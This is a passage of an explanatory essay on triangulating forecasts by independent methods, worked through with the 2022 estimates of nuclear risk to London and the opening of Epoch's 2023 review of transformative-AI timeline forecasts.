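# Triangulating forecasts: estimating AI and catastrophic risk by several independent methods

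## Why estimate the same thing in several ways

Triangulation in forecasting means estimating one quantity by several methods that could fail for different reasons, then comparing the results. The term comes from surveyors, who locate a distant point by taking bearings on it from two or more known places. Forecasters use the same idea for quantities with no track record. A meteorologist who gives a chance of rain every day can eventually check her method against thousands of outcomes. Nobody has such a record for the chance of a nuclear strike or the arrival date of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did), but forecasters can still check their methods against each other.

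Triangulation varies the method, and one person can do it alone, whereas asking many people the same question varies the person and leaves the method to chance. Both rely on the same statistics. Crowd averages are often accurate because individual mistakes cancel. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) ties the uncontroversial version of this claim to conditions that go back to Francis Galton in 1907: judgments that are largely unbiased and largely independent. A hundred people who all extend the same line on the same chart are not independent, and their average is little better than one person's extrapolation.

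### Four routes to an estimate

A route is a complete way of getting from inputs to a numerical estimate. Four kinds are common in forecasting, and a traveller estimating how long it takes to get to the airport could use all four.

Decomposition splits the question into steps, estimates each, and combines them. The traveller adds ten minutes' walk to the station, 35 minutes on the train and ten minutes' walk to the terminal, and gets 55 minutes. To estimate a probability, the forecaster multiplies instead, for example taking the chance of a war, times the chance that it turns nuclear, times the chance that a warhead then reaches a particular city. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated the risk to London along these lines in 2022. Decomposition typically fails because the forecaster has left out a step, such as the wait on the platform. Errors in the steps can also compound. MacGregor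 and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

A base rate is how often something has happened, or how long it has taken, in similar past cases. The traveller's last ten trips took 80 minutes on average. Forecasting from a broad class of past cases is called taking the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which uses the details of the case at hand. Its weak point is the choice of past cases. If all ten trips were on Friday evenings, they are a poor guide to a Tuesday morning. For rare events, there may be only one similar case or none, and the forecaster has to decide what counts as similar.

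An explicit model computes the answer from stated inputs and rules. For example, a route-planning app combines timetables with current traffic and estimates 60 minutes. Its accuracy is limited by its structure, which may leave out a rail strike or a heavy suitcase. Direct judgment is the traveller's overall opinion, such as "about an hour and a quarter". It can draw on things nobody has written down, but people lean on the first number that comes to mind, and nobody else can inspect the steps.

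The traveller now has estimates of 55, 80, 60 and 75 minutes. They partly rely on the same evidence, because her opinion comes largely from remembering the same ten trips, and both the app and her own sum use the railway's timetable. We can calculate how much this overlap weakens the combined evidence.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose that n routes each estimate the same date. Each has an error variance of s², the average of its squared misses, and each pair has an error correlation of r, the degree to which two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Unrelated errors have r = 0 and identical ones have r = 1. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Taking the mean divides that variance by n², which leaves:

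variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If three estimates of a date each have a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 3 years and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their mean is 9/3 = 3, and its standard error is 1.7 years. If the correlation r between each pair of errors is 0.8, the variance is 9 × 2.6/3 = 7.8, and the standard error is 2.8 years, only slightly below the 3 years of a single estimate. Dividing the number of estimates, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r gives the number of independent estimates that would have the same standard error.

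| Routes averaged | Error correlation | Standard error of the mean | Equivalent independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 years | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.3 years | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.8 years | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.7 years | 1.22 |

Adding more methods of the same sort barely helps. At r = 0.8, even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low".

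Real guesses show the same diminishing returns. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a classroom-style exercise in which people guessed the value of the nickels in a bottle. The correct answer was $69. On average, one person's guess was off by $45, the average of two people's guesses by $35, and the average of three people's by $30. The formula reproduces those figures with a correlation of about 0.2, if average error shrinks in proportion to standard error.

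A less accurate method can therefore be the better one to add. If a forecaster has an estimate with a standard error of 3 years and averages it with another of equal quality whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the mean has a standard error of 2.8 years. If she instead averages it with a cruder estimate that has a standard error of 4 years but uncorrelated errors, the mean has a standard error of 2.5 years. Davis-Stober and colleagues show more generally that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one most different from the others, ideally one whose errors are negatively correlated with theirs. They also show how to calculate the point at which extra difference stops making up for lost skill.

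Each estimate is the sum of the truth, a bias that all the routes share, and an error of its own. Averaging reduces the scatter from the separate errors but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If all three routes give dates 5 years too late on average, a single route has a typical error (the root of the mean squared miss) of 5.8 years. Averaging three routes with independent errors lowers this to 5.3 years, and adding more routes can't bring it below 5. A common data set, or an assumption that everyone in a field makes, can produce such a bias.

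Averaging estimates with different biases can cancel some of their error. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) illustrates this with a true value of 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, an error of 15, which is also the expected error from picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 have the same individual errors but average to 95, an error of 5. The gain comes entirely from "bracketing", which means having estimates on both sides of the truth. Methods with different weaknesses are more likely to bracket the truth than repeated uses of one method.

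### Combining probabilities

Dates can simply be averaged, but with probabilities the result can depend heavily on which kind of average is used. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) discusses several methods for combining probabilities in fields where hard data are scarce.

Suppose one method gives a 1% chance of some event and another gives 50%. Their ordinary (linear) average is 25.5%. Another way to combine them is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds are 1/99, or 0.0101, for 1% and 1 for 50%. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%. The linear average is almost three times as large.

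The argument for the linear average is that one of the routes may be right and the forecaster does not know which. If a route that gives 1% and a route that gives 50% are equally likely to be right, the combined probability must be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50%, or 25.5%. The same reasoning allows unequal weights, and Epoch, an AI research institute, put weights on competing AI timelines in 2023. The drawback is that the linear average barely changes when a small estimate becomes much smaller. If the lower estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the average falls only from 25.5% to 25.0%.

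The geometric mean of odds drops from 9% to 1% in that case. Its defenders treat each estimate as based on partial evidence, so they consider the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand informative. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. If a report multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the earlier 9% becomes about 50% in either order. The linear average gives 50% if the forecasters update first and 77% if they pool first.

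With the geometric mean, one overconfident forecaster can pull the result towards zero, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero. For a rare catastrophe, this is a serious defect if the low number comes from a model that may be entirely wrong, and the linear average is then the better choice. The geometric mean has the stronger case where several people have each weighed part of the evidence with some care.

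### The use of disagreement

A traveller with four estimates should ask why the timetable sum is 25 minutes below her past trips, rather than just average all four. The average is 67.5 minutes, which might make her miss her flight. Comparing the sum with her past trips reminds her of the wait on the platform and the train that always stops outside the airport, which she would not have noticed were missing from either number alone. She can then correct the sum.

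A rough calculation shows how large a gap should prompt this kind of search. If two estimates each have standard error s and their errors have correlation r, the difference between them has variance 2s²(1 − r). For standard errors of 3 years, the typical gap is 4.2 years if the errors are uncorrelated and 1.9 years if r = 0.8. A gap of ten years would be surprising in either case, and would most likely mean that one estimate has an understated error or depends on an assumption the other does not share. Closely related methods will usually give estimates within a few years of each other, whether or not those estimates are close to the truth.

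A wide spread also suggests that the average may be less accurate. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasters disagreed more. The real crowd had only a moderate advantage over its members, while simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most individuals almost every time.

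When two estimates of the same quantity differ, people don't seem to look for the cause by default. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment in which subjects estimated a quantity by two methods and then reconciled the results. The subjects tended to average, and their revised estimates generally fell between the original two. Averaging is sensible when the estimates differ because of random error, but not when one method has left out a step.

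### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of this in the laboratory, mostly with questions whose answers they could look up. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Half then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give a new answer. The other half simply guessed again. Averaging the two answers reduced error by 4.1% for students who had changed their assumptions and by 0.3% for those who had only guessed again. Averaging a first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. The two answers bracketed the true date in 13.6% of cases with changed assumptions, 7.9% with plain repetition and 17.6% with another person. The effects were modest, and about a quarter of the students who changed their assumptions became less accurate.

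Waiting between estimates may have some of the same effect. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight general knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two answers helped people more when they gave the second three weeks later rather than immediately, presumably because they had half forgotten the first.

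Later work has made the result for changed assumptions look fragile. White and Antonakis re-analysed the Basel data with other measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about the benefit of the special instructions. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied with a list of eight papers that found gains from averaging one person's estimates, including the critics' own, so the dispute is more about the instructions than about averaging. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants to test one part of the instructions, which asks people whether their first guess was too high or too low. The question made people more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than their first. This helped when the true answer was extreme, but for most questions with moderate answers it reduced the gain from averaging and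 sometimes reversed it.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, compared the Basel instructions with a change of method. Their 285 participants estimated properties of animals, such as lifespan and brain weight. One group based its second estimate on two similar animals, which is close to using a small reference class. That group had the largest average reduction in error, between 2.6% and 3.9%. But when the analysis gave less weight to the participants at either extreme, as Herzog and Hertwig's had done, the Basel instructions came out ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant. The more robust finding was that consulting another person beat consulting oneself again, in about 50% of comparisons against 43%.

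The evidence on decomposition is more dramatic but also more mixed. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reported an experiment in which 151 subjects received either a direct or a decomposed version of a problem. It concluded that decomposition improves judgment, especially where people know little. A 1994 experiment by MacGregor and Armstrong found limits to this benefit. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and gave them ten problems, either whole or in parts. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, in which 1 is perfect and 10 means wrong by a factor of ten.

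For the six quantities in the millions or above, the median error ratio fell from about 27 with direct guesses to about 8.5 with decomposition. (The paper's summary, "approximately a 20-fold improvement", is the median difference between the ratios, so it overstates the proportional gain.) Direct guesses of the yearly number of American car accidents were off by a factor of 93, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. For four smaller quantities, the median error ratio rose from about 3.4 to about 10.5. The worst case was the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, where the error grew from a factor of 5 to 47. People were as uncertain about the parts as about the whole, and many did not know one of the parts, the population of the United States. Splitting a question helps if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, but it makes the estimate worse if they are just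 as hard and their errors multiply.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (Keck and Tang, 2020) reports the experiment closest to triangulation proper. It varied the method and measured how the correlation between errors changed. Keck and Tang told some participants to answer by intuition within a few seconds and others to reason carefully with no time limit. When 152 participants dated historical events, the errors of two careful reasoners correlated at 0.18, those of two intuitive judges at 0.07, and those of one of each at −0.03. The average of 48 careful reasoners was off by 88 years and that of 48 intuitive judges by 82 years, while the average of 24 of each was off by 52 years.

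In another study by Keck and Tang, 98 people gave probabilities for the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup. Errors measured against the betting odds had correlations of about 0.8 within each method and 0.41 across methods. Against the actual results, mixed crowds of 31 had a Brier score (a squared-error measure on which lower is better) of 0.69, compared with 0.75 for single-method crowds. In a third study, 3,695 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Careful reasoning was individually more accurate, but adding intuitive judges still improved the average, as would be expected from a cruder method with unrelated errors. However, different people used each method, and Keck and Tang leave to future research whether one forecaster can get the same independence by switching methods.

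### From quiz questions to rare events

Some of these studies involved real forecasts. Besides the football matches, Gaertig and Simmons used basketball games and stock prices, and Herzog and Hertwig report similar gains for predictions of the 2007 Swiss election. But these are all familiar kinds of events that happen often. Forecasters of nuclear war or transformative AI have far less evidence, and much of their error probably comes from shared ignorance, which averaging doesn't reduce.

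MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to misjudge tiny probabilities, such as the yearly chance of dying from botulism (about one in 100 million), just as they misjudge huge numbers. If so, decomposition should help with rare events by replacing one unfamiliar number with several familiar ones, but none of their ten problems tested this. Stated ranges are not much of a safeguard either. Participants in the animal study gave ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

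The formula applies to any quantity, but it needs a value for the correlation, r. Keck and Tang could calculate r because they had the right answers, or at least the betting odds, for every question. Forecasters have no such list for a nuclear strike, so they have to judge the correlation indirectly, by tracing each method back to its inputs and counting how many the methods share.

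## The risk of a nuclear strike on London, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. Some people in large Western cities wondered whether to leave. Between 6 and 10 March, Samotsvety (2022) tried to answer this question for London by asking eight forecasters, five of them members of the group, to estimate a Londoner's chance of dying in a nuclear explosion within the next month.

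They split the question into four steps. The pooled forecast gave a 0.067% chance of nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia within the month. If that happened, there was an 18% chance that a weapon would hit central London. In that case a well-informed resident had a 25% chance of failing to get out beforehand, and 78% of the people still in the city would die. Multiplying these gives:

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

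This is about 24 deaths per million people. Someone with 50 years left to live would lose about ten hours of life on average by staying. Samotsvety did not recommend evacuation, because for most people the lost work and inconvenience of leaving would outweigh those ten hours.

These figures leave out the highest and lowest answers. Samotsvety pooled the rest using the geometric mean of odds, which is sensitive to answers close to zero, and one forecaster had given a very low chance of nuclear war. Including every answer lowers the estimate for the first step from 0.067% to 0.034% and the final figure from 24 deaths per million to 3.1. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 per million. Trimming was a sensible response to such a spread, but it changed the final figure by a factor of eight, which is as large as some of the disagreements with outsiders described below.

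The pooled figure is also a best guess, and is lower than the expected risk, which averages over the ways the guess could be wrong. In the comments on the post, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 25% chance that the estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. A reader calculated that this would make the expected risk 0.75 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.75 times the published one. Lifland decided those chances were too high and cut them to about 10% and 0.5%, which would still roughly double the estimate.

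### A base rate for something that has never happened

Nuño Sempere, another of the eight, published a short program that estimates the first step differently. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a short or empty record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance of happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Sempere counted 69 years without a nuclear exchange, from 1953 to 2022, which gives a chance of 1/71, or 1.4% a year. (Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, gives 1/75.) The monthly equivalent of 1/71 is 1 − (70/71)^(1/12), or 0.118%. Sempere then halved it to 0.059%, commenting that "Laplace tends to overestimate stuff".

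This is very close to the group's 0.067%, but the match is weak evidence. Without the halving, the base rate would be almost twice the group's figure, and the historical record doesn't establish that a half is the right multiplier. Sempere was also one of the eight forecasters. His program uses the group's estimate of the chance of a strike on London, so he had seen at least some of the group's numbers when he wrote it.

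Commenters under the post looked for a more principled adjustment. One suggested changing the starting assumption, as Daniel Filan, another of the eight, had done. Someone who knew no history might give odds of 20 to 1 against a nuclear exchange in a given year, rather than the even odds built into Laplace's rule. Adding 70 years without an exchange makes the odds 90 to 1. Another commenter gave a reason for using a multiplier. If a nuclear exchange can only follow some earlier event that has also never happened, the forecaster should apply Laplace's rule to that event and multiply the result by the chance that it leads to an exchange. But this commenter would not have set the multiplier as low as a half.

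A bigger problem is that Laplace's rule estimates the risk in an average month, while March 2022 was the first full month of a major war on NATO's border. Another reader asked why the forecast for such a month looked like a base rate. According to Samotsvety's discussion thread, Lifland replied that he had started from 0.1% for an ordinary year and multiplied by ten because of the war, which gives about 0.08% a month. Sempere's halved base rate is 0.7% a year, or about 0.06% a month, with no adjustment for the war. The two monthly figures are close even though Sempere's estimate for an ordinary year is seven times Lifland's. Filan also started from Laplace's rule, but tripled the odds because of the invasion and arrived at 0.18% a month, three times Sempere's figure.

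Misha Yagudin, also of Samotsvety, suggested a limit on the wartime adjustment. If the average risk is fixed and crises like this one take up at least a tenth of the time, the risk during a crisis can be at most ten times the average. Lifland's multiplier is at that limit. Lifland also said that modelling Putin's decisions gave results "in the same ballpark", but he published no numbers for that method.

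### Estimates from outside the group

Several other people estimated the same risk, and most of their estimates were higher. Jacob Hilton's earlier estimate was about ten times higher, with roughly four times the chance of a nuclear exchange and twice the chance of dying in London if one occurred. The comparison is rough because Hilton forecast the risk over the whole crisis, and Samotsvety guessed that he would place a quarter of it in the coming month. A reader's comment in Forecasting Newsletter's *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022) gives Hilton's estimate of the chance of nuclear war as 1%, and a quarter of that is about four times Samotsvety's 0.067%. Samotsvety took the wording of their question and its four steps from Hilton, so the two estimates differed only in the numbers.

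Filan's estimate was about 100 deaths per million, compared with Samotsvety's 24. Samotsvety called his write-up independent, but he had taken its structure and some of its numbers from a talk by Sempere. Samotsvety also included his forecasts in their aggregate, so their estimate is partly based on his.

Samotsvety also commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, who had been following the war more closely. He gave a 3% chance of nuclear escalation in Ukraine, with a range of 1% to 8%, and a 55% chance that it would then spread to NATO, with a range of 10% to 90%. Samotsvety converted this to 1.3% a year (the central figures multiply to 1.65%) and described it as in line with their own 0.8%. But multiplying the ends of his ranges gives 0.1% to 7.2%, so almost any forecast would have been consistent with his estimate.

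Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America, made the most detailed challenge. He added a first step, a conventional war between NATO and Russia, and put its chance at 5% a year. He put the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25%, which gives a 1.25% chance of nuclear war a year, or 0.10% a month. His other steps follow Samotsvety's.

| Step | Samotsvety | Filan | Scoblic |
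|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.18% | 0.10% |
| A weapon then hits London | 18% | 25% | 65% |
| Resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Resident who stayed dies | 78% | 50% | 78% |
| Deaths per million | 24 | about 100 | 370 |

Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports forecasts made in the same month by 13 people with strong records on that forecasting site and less connection to Samotsvety. Their median chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia before the end of 2022 was 0.35%, or about 0.04% a month if the risk was constant. Full-scale meant that each side launched at least 100 warheads, which would very probably include a strike on London. Samotsvety's comparable monthly figure is 0.067% × 18%, or 0.012%, about a third as high.

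### Three baselines and two averages

Samotsvety, Scoblic and the Metaculus report all refer to the same earlier estimate of the risk in an ordinary year. Luisa Rodríguez of Rethink Priorities (2019) put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, the average of three estimates. A model that extrapolates from past false alarms and covers only accidental war gave a median of 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. A survey of 50 national security experts gave 0.24%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.01%.

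These were the most independent methods anyone used in this case, and the highest estimate was 90 times the lowest. The ordinary mean of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01% is 0.38%, but the geometric mean is 0.13%. Rodríguez used the ordinary mean for lack of time and warned readers not to put much weight on the result. Samotsvety preferred 0.13%. They also trusted the superforecasters most, which favours a lower baseline whichever mean is used.

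### Scoblic's objections

Scoblic's total is about 15 times Samotsvety's. Scoblic's estimate is higher by a factor of 1.6 for the chance of a nuclear exchange, 3.6 for the chance that it reaches London, and 2.8 for the chance of failing to escape.

Scoblic objected mainly to the 18%. It implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between NATO and Russia would not include a strike on London, and strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it begins. Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and London is the capital of a nuclear power. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that an annual war game "ends the same way every time." With so little data, Scoblic thought even odds would be reasonable, but his own estimate was 65%.

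Yagudin and Sempere replied that an open question does not require a forecast near 50%. They listed four possible outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25%, and that the fear of retaliation against Moscow is a reason to go lower for escalation. Scoblic pointed out that the answer depends on how one divides the outcomes. Splitting "containment" into one battlefield, one region and one country would make escalation look less likely without any new information. He was right, but the same objection applies to his own starting point of even odds, which comes from a list of two outcomes.

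Later evidence on this question is also opinion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops held in 2024, where 36 experts and forecasters estimated the chances of escalation in invented crises. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would be more likely to stop at a lower level than to escalate further. This is closer to Samotsvety's view than to Scoblic's, although the workshops counted even a demonstration blast outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, which makes stopping early more likely. Participants' estimates of all-out war differed by many orders of magnitude. Samotsvety had discounted Scoblic's higher figure partly because experts tend to be more pessimistic than forecasters, but the workshops found no relationship between participants' field of expertise and how likely they thought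 escalation was.

The disagreement about evacuation was mostly about what the question meant. Scoblic had pictured people trying to leave after nuclear war had begun in Europe, with everyone else on the same roads. Samotsvety meant readers who had decided in advance which events would make them leave, and who would leave earlier. Scoblic accepted that such people would have a better chance, but doubted that many would follow their plan or stay away for months. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called this a "fake disagreement" and halved Scoblic's total to allow for it, which left an eightfold gap. In June, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that "there's no way to outrun a strategic nuclear war", but they were considering the collapse that would follow as well as the explosions.

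Samotsvety claimed that two corrections would remove the gap altogether. The first, using their evacuation figure, lowers Scoblic's estimate from 370 to about 132 per million. The second was to replace Rodríguez's 0.38% with 0.13%, which Scoblic agreed would lower his estimate a bit. However, the calculation in his table doesn't use the 0.38%. It gets the chance of nuclear war from 5% × 25%. Even if he had adopted Samotsvety's 0.067%, his estimate would still have been about 85 per million, 3.6 times theirs. The remaining difference comes entirely from escalation to London, the one step for which neither side had much evidence.

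### The October check

By the autumn Russia was losing ground and had announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Samotsvety (2022) updated their forecast in early October with seven forecasters and a new set of steps. Their pooled chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month was 5.3%. If it did, the chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine within the following month was 2.5%. If the conflict spread, the chance that a weapon would hit London within a further month was 14%.

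The update also lists earlier forecasts, but it misreports Scoblic's. It gives his chance of a nuclear exchange within a month as 5%, and the implied chance of a strike on London as 3.2%. In his own table, 5% is the yearly chance of a conventional war. His monthly chance of a nuclear exchange was 0.10%, which implies a 0.07% chance of a strike on London, almost 50 times lower than the update's figure.

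This time Samotsvety also asked each forecaster directly for the chance of a strike on London in October, so they could compare two estimates of nearly the same quantity. Multiplying the unrounded probabilities for each step gives 0.053025 × 0.0254 × 0.1424 = 0.00019, or 0.019%. The pooled direct estimate was 0.066%, more than three times as high.

Sempere had expected the multiplied figure to be the higher one, because its steps allow up to a month each and so cover as much as three months, while the direct question covered only October. He considered a threefold difference fairly normal for probabilities below 1% and said he would give more weight to the multiplied figure. Yagudin had also predicted a mismatch, because he thought people have little feel for such small numbers unless they break them down.

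The direct question also covers a strike on London without any earlier use of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which the steps leave out. Samotsvety asked about this case too, and the pooled estimate was 0.006%. Adding it raises the total from the steps to only about 0.025%, so a gap remains between the group's direct and step-by-step estimates.

Samotsvety published all seven forecasters' answers to each question without names. A reader of the October post on the Samotsvety discussion page assumed that every list kept the forecasters in the same order and compared each person's direct answer with the product of that person's estimates for the steps. The ratios for individual forecasters ran from 0.57 to 48. The table below adds each forecaster's estimate for strikes without nuclear use in Ukraine. Its first two columns are recalculated from the published lists and depend on the same assumption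 about order.

| Forecaster | Steps multiplied | With strikes not preceded by use in Ukraine | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62% | 1.69% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.054% | 0.056% | 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.0026% | 0.1251% | 0.1251% |
| 4 | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 0.0018% | 0.0027% | 0.0144% |
| 6 | 0.0048% | 0.014% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.175% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| Pooled without highest and lowest | 0.012% | 0.034% | 0.066% |

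Multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities before pooling lowers the result from 0.019% to 0.012%, mainly because of trimming. Samotsvety trimmed each step separately, so they removed different people's answers each time. For example, Forecaster 6 gave the highest chance that nuclear conflict would spread (30%) and the lowest chance that it would then reach London (0.2%), and trimming removed both answers.

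Including the missing route shrinks the gap to a factor of two. Forecaster 3 thought that nearly all the danger to London came from a strike with no earlier use in Ukraine, but trimming removed this answer from the pooled 0.006% because it was the highest on its list. The rest of the gap comes from forecasters 5 and 6, whose direct answers were five and nine times the totals implied by their own steps. Forecasters 1 and 7 gave direct answers below their totals, as Sempere had expected.

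Forecaster 3's direct answer matches the total to four digits, so this forecaster almost certainly calculated it from the other answers. Forecaster 2 may well have done the same. A direct answer calculated this way repeats the decomposition, so the agreement between them is no evidence that either is right. The multiplied figure that Sempere preferred leaves out a route that at least one forecaster considered the main one. The total of 0.034% includes that route and is probably the better estimate of what the group believed.

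### What a quiet month can show

No nuclear weapon hit London, but that is only very weak evidence for one forecast over the other. In March, Samotsvety's steps implied a 99.988% chance that London would escape a strike that month, and Scoblic's implied 99.93%. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should have put 50.01% on Samotsvety's after the month passed without a strike. At that rate, it would take nearly 350 years without a strike for the odds to reach ten to one in Samotsvety's favour.

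Forecasts of the first step are easier to test. In October the seven forecasters put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at between 0.5% and 42%. Russia did not use one, which favours the lowest forecast over the highest by 1.7 to 1. This is weak evidence, which would raise someone's confidence in the lowest forecast over the highest from 50% to about 63%.

Conditional forecasts may never be tested, because their conditions may never occur. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Bob Woodward reported that US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew from the city in November 2022 before they could be encircled. Similarly, if a war stays non-nuclear, nobody can observe whether a nuclear war would have reached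 London, the point on which Scoblic and Samotsvety differed most.

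## Epoch's comparison of AI timelines, 2023

AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and by 2023 people had produced them by very different methods. Early that year, Epoch AI published a review of ten such forecasts by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla. *AI timelines, AI skepticism, and lock-in*, an issue of the newsletter Future Matters, called the review the best existing summary of the subject.

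Five of the forecasts came from explicit models. The other five were judgments: a survey of 738 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the pooled forecasts of 314 Metaculus users, a forecast by eight Samotsvety members, and the personal views of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, both of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Eight Epoch staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgment by how much they trusted the forecaster's probabilities on this question.

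| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Models combined | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
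| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal view | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal view | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Judgments combined | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

### Biological anchors

Cotra built this model in 2019 and 2020. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

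Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra made six estimates from biology. The "lifetime" anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments, and she gave it a weight of 5%. The "evolution" anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP, and got 10%. The "genome" anchor is based on a model with as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes. It comes to about 10^33 FLOP and also got 10%.

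The other three anchors assume a neural network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network must work on a task before it gets feedback to learn from, which could be seconds or years. Cotra gave these three a combined weight of 65% and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

The model then forecasts what developers can afford, based on the falling price of computation, growth in spending, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. It compares this forecast with the range of requirements to give a probability for each year, with a median of 2052. All six anchors rely on the same forecast, so an error in it moves every anchor's date in the same direction. This limits the model's value as a triangulation in its own right, even though the anchors differ by a factor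 of up to ten trillion.

### Semi-informative priors and the other models

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental work, would arrive. He tried to use as little information about AI as possible, and started from Laplace's rule of succession, the formula Sempere later used for nuclear war. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the plain rule doesn't work here because in 1956, when researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College conference, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten.

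Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance, based on how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken. If the chance in the first year is 1/a, then after n years without success the chance in the next year is 1/(a + n). The chance of success at some point in the next m years is:

m / (a + n + m − 1)

With a starting chance of 1 in 300, 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 more years to 2036, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. (Epoch's summary puts the starting chance itself at 4%, which must be a slip. That would give about 15% by 2036, whereas the summary's own table has 4%.)

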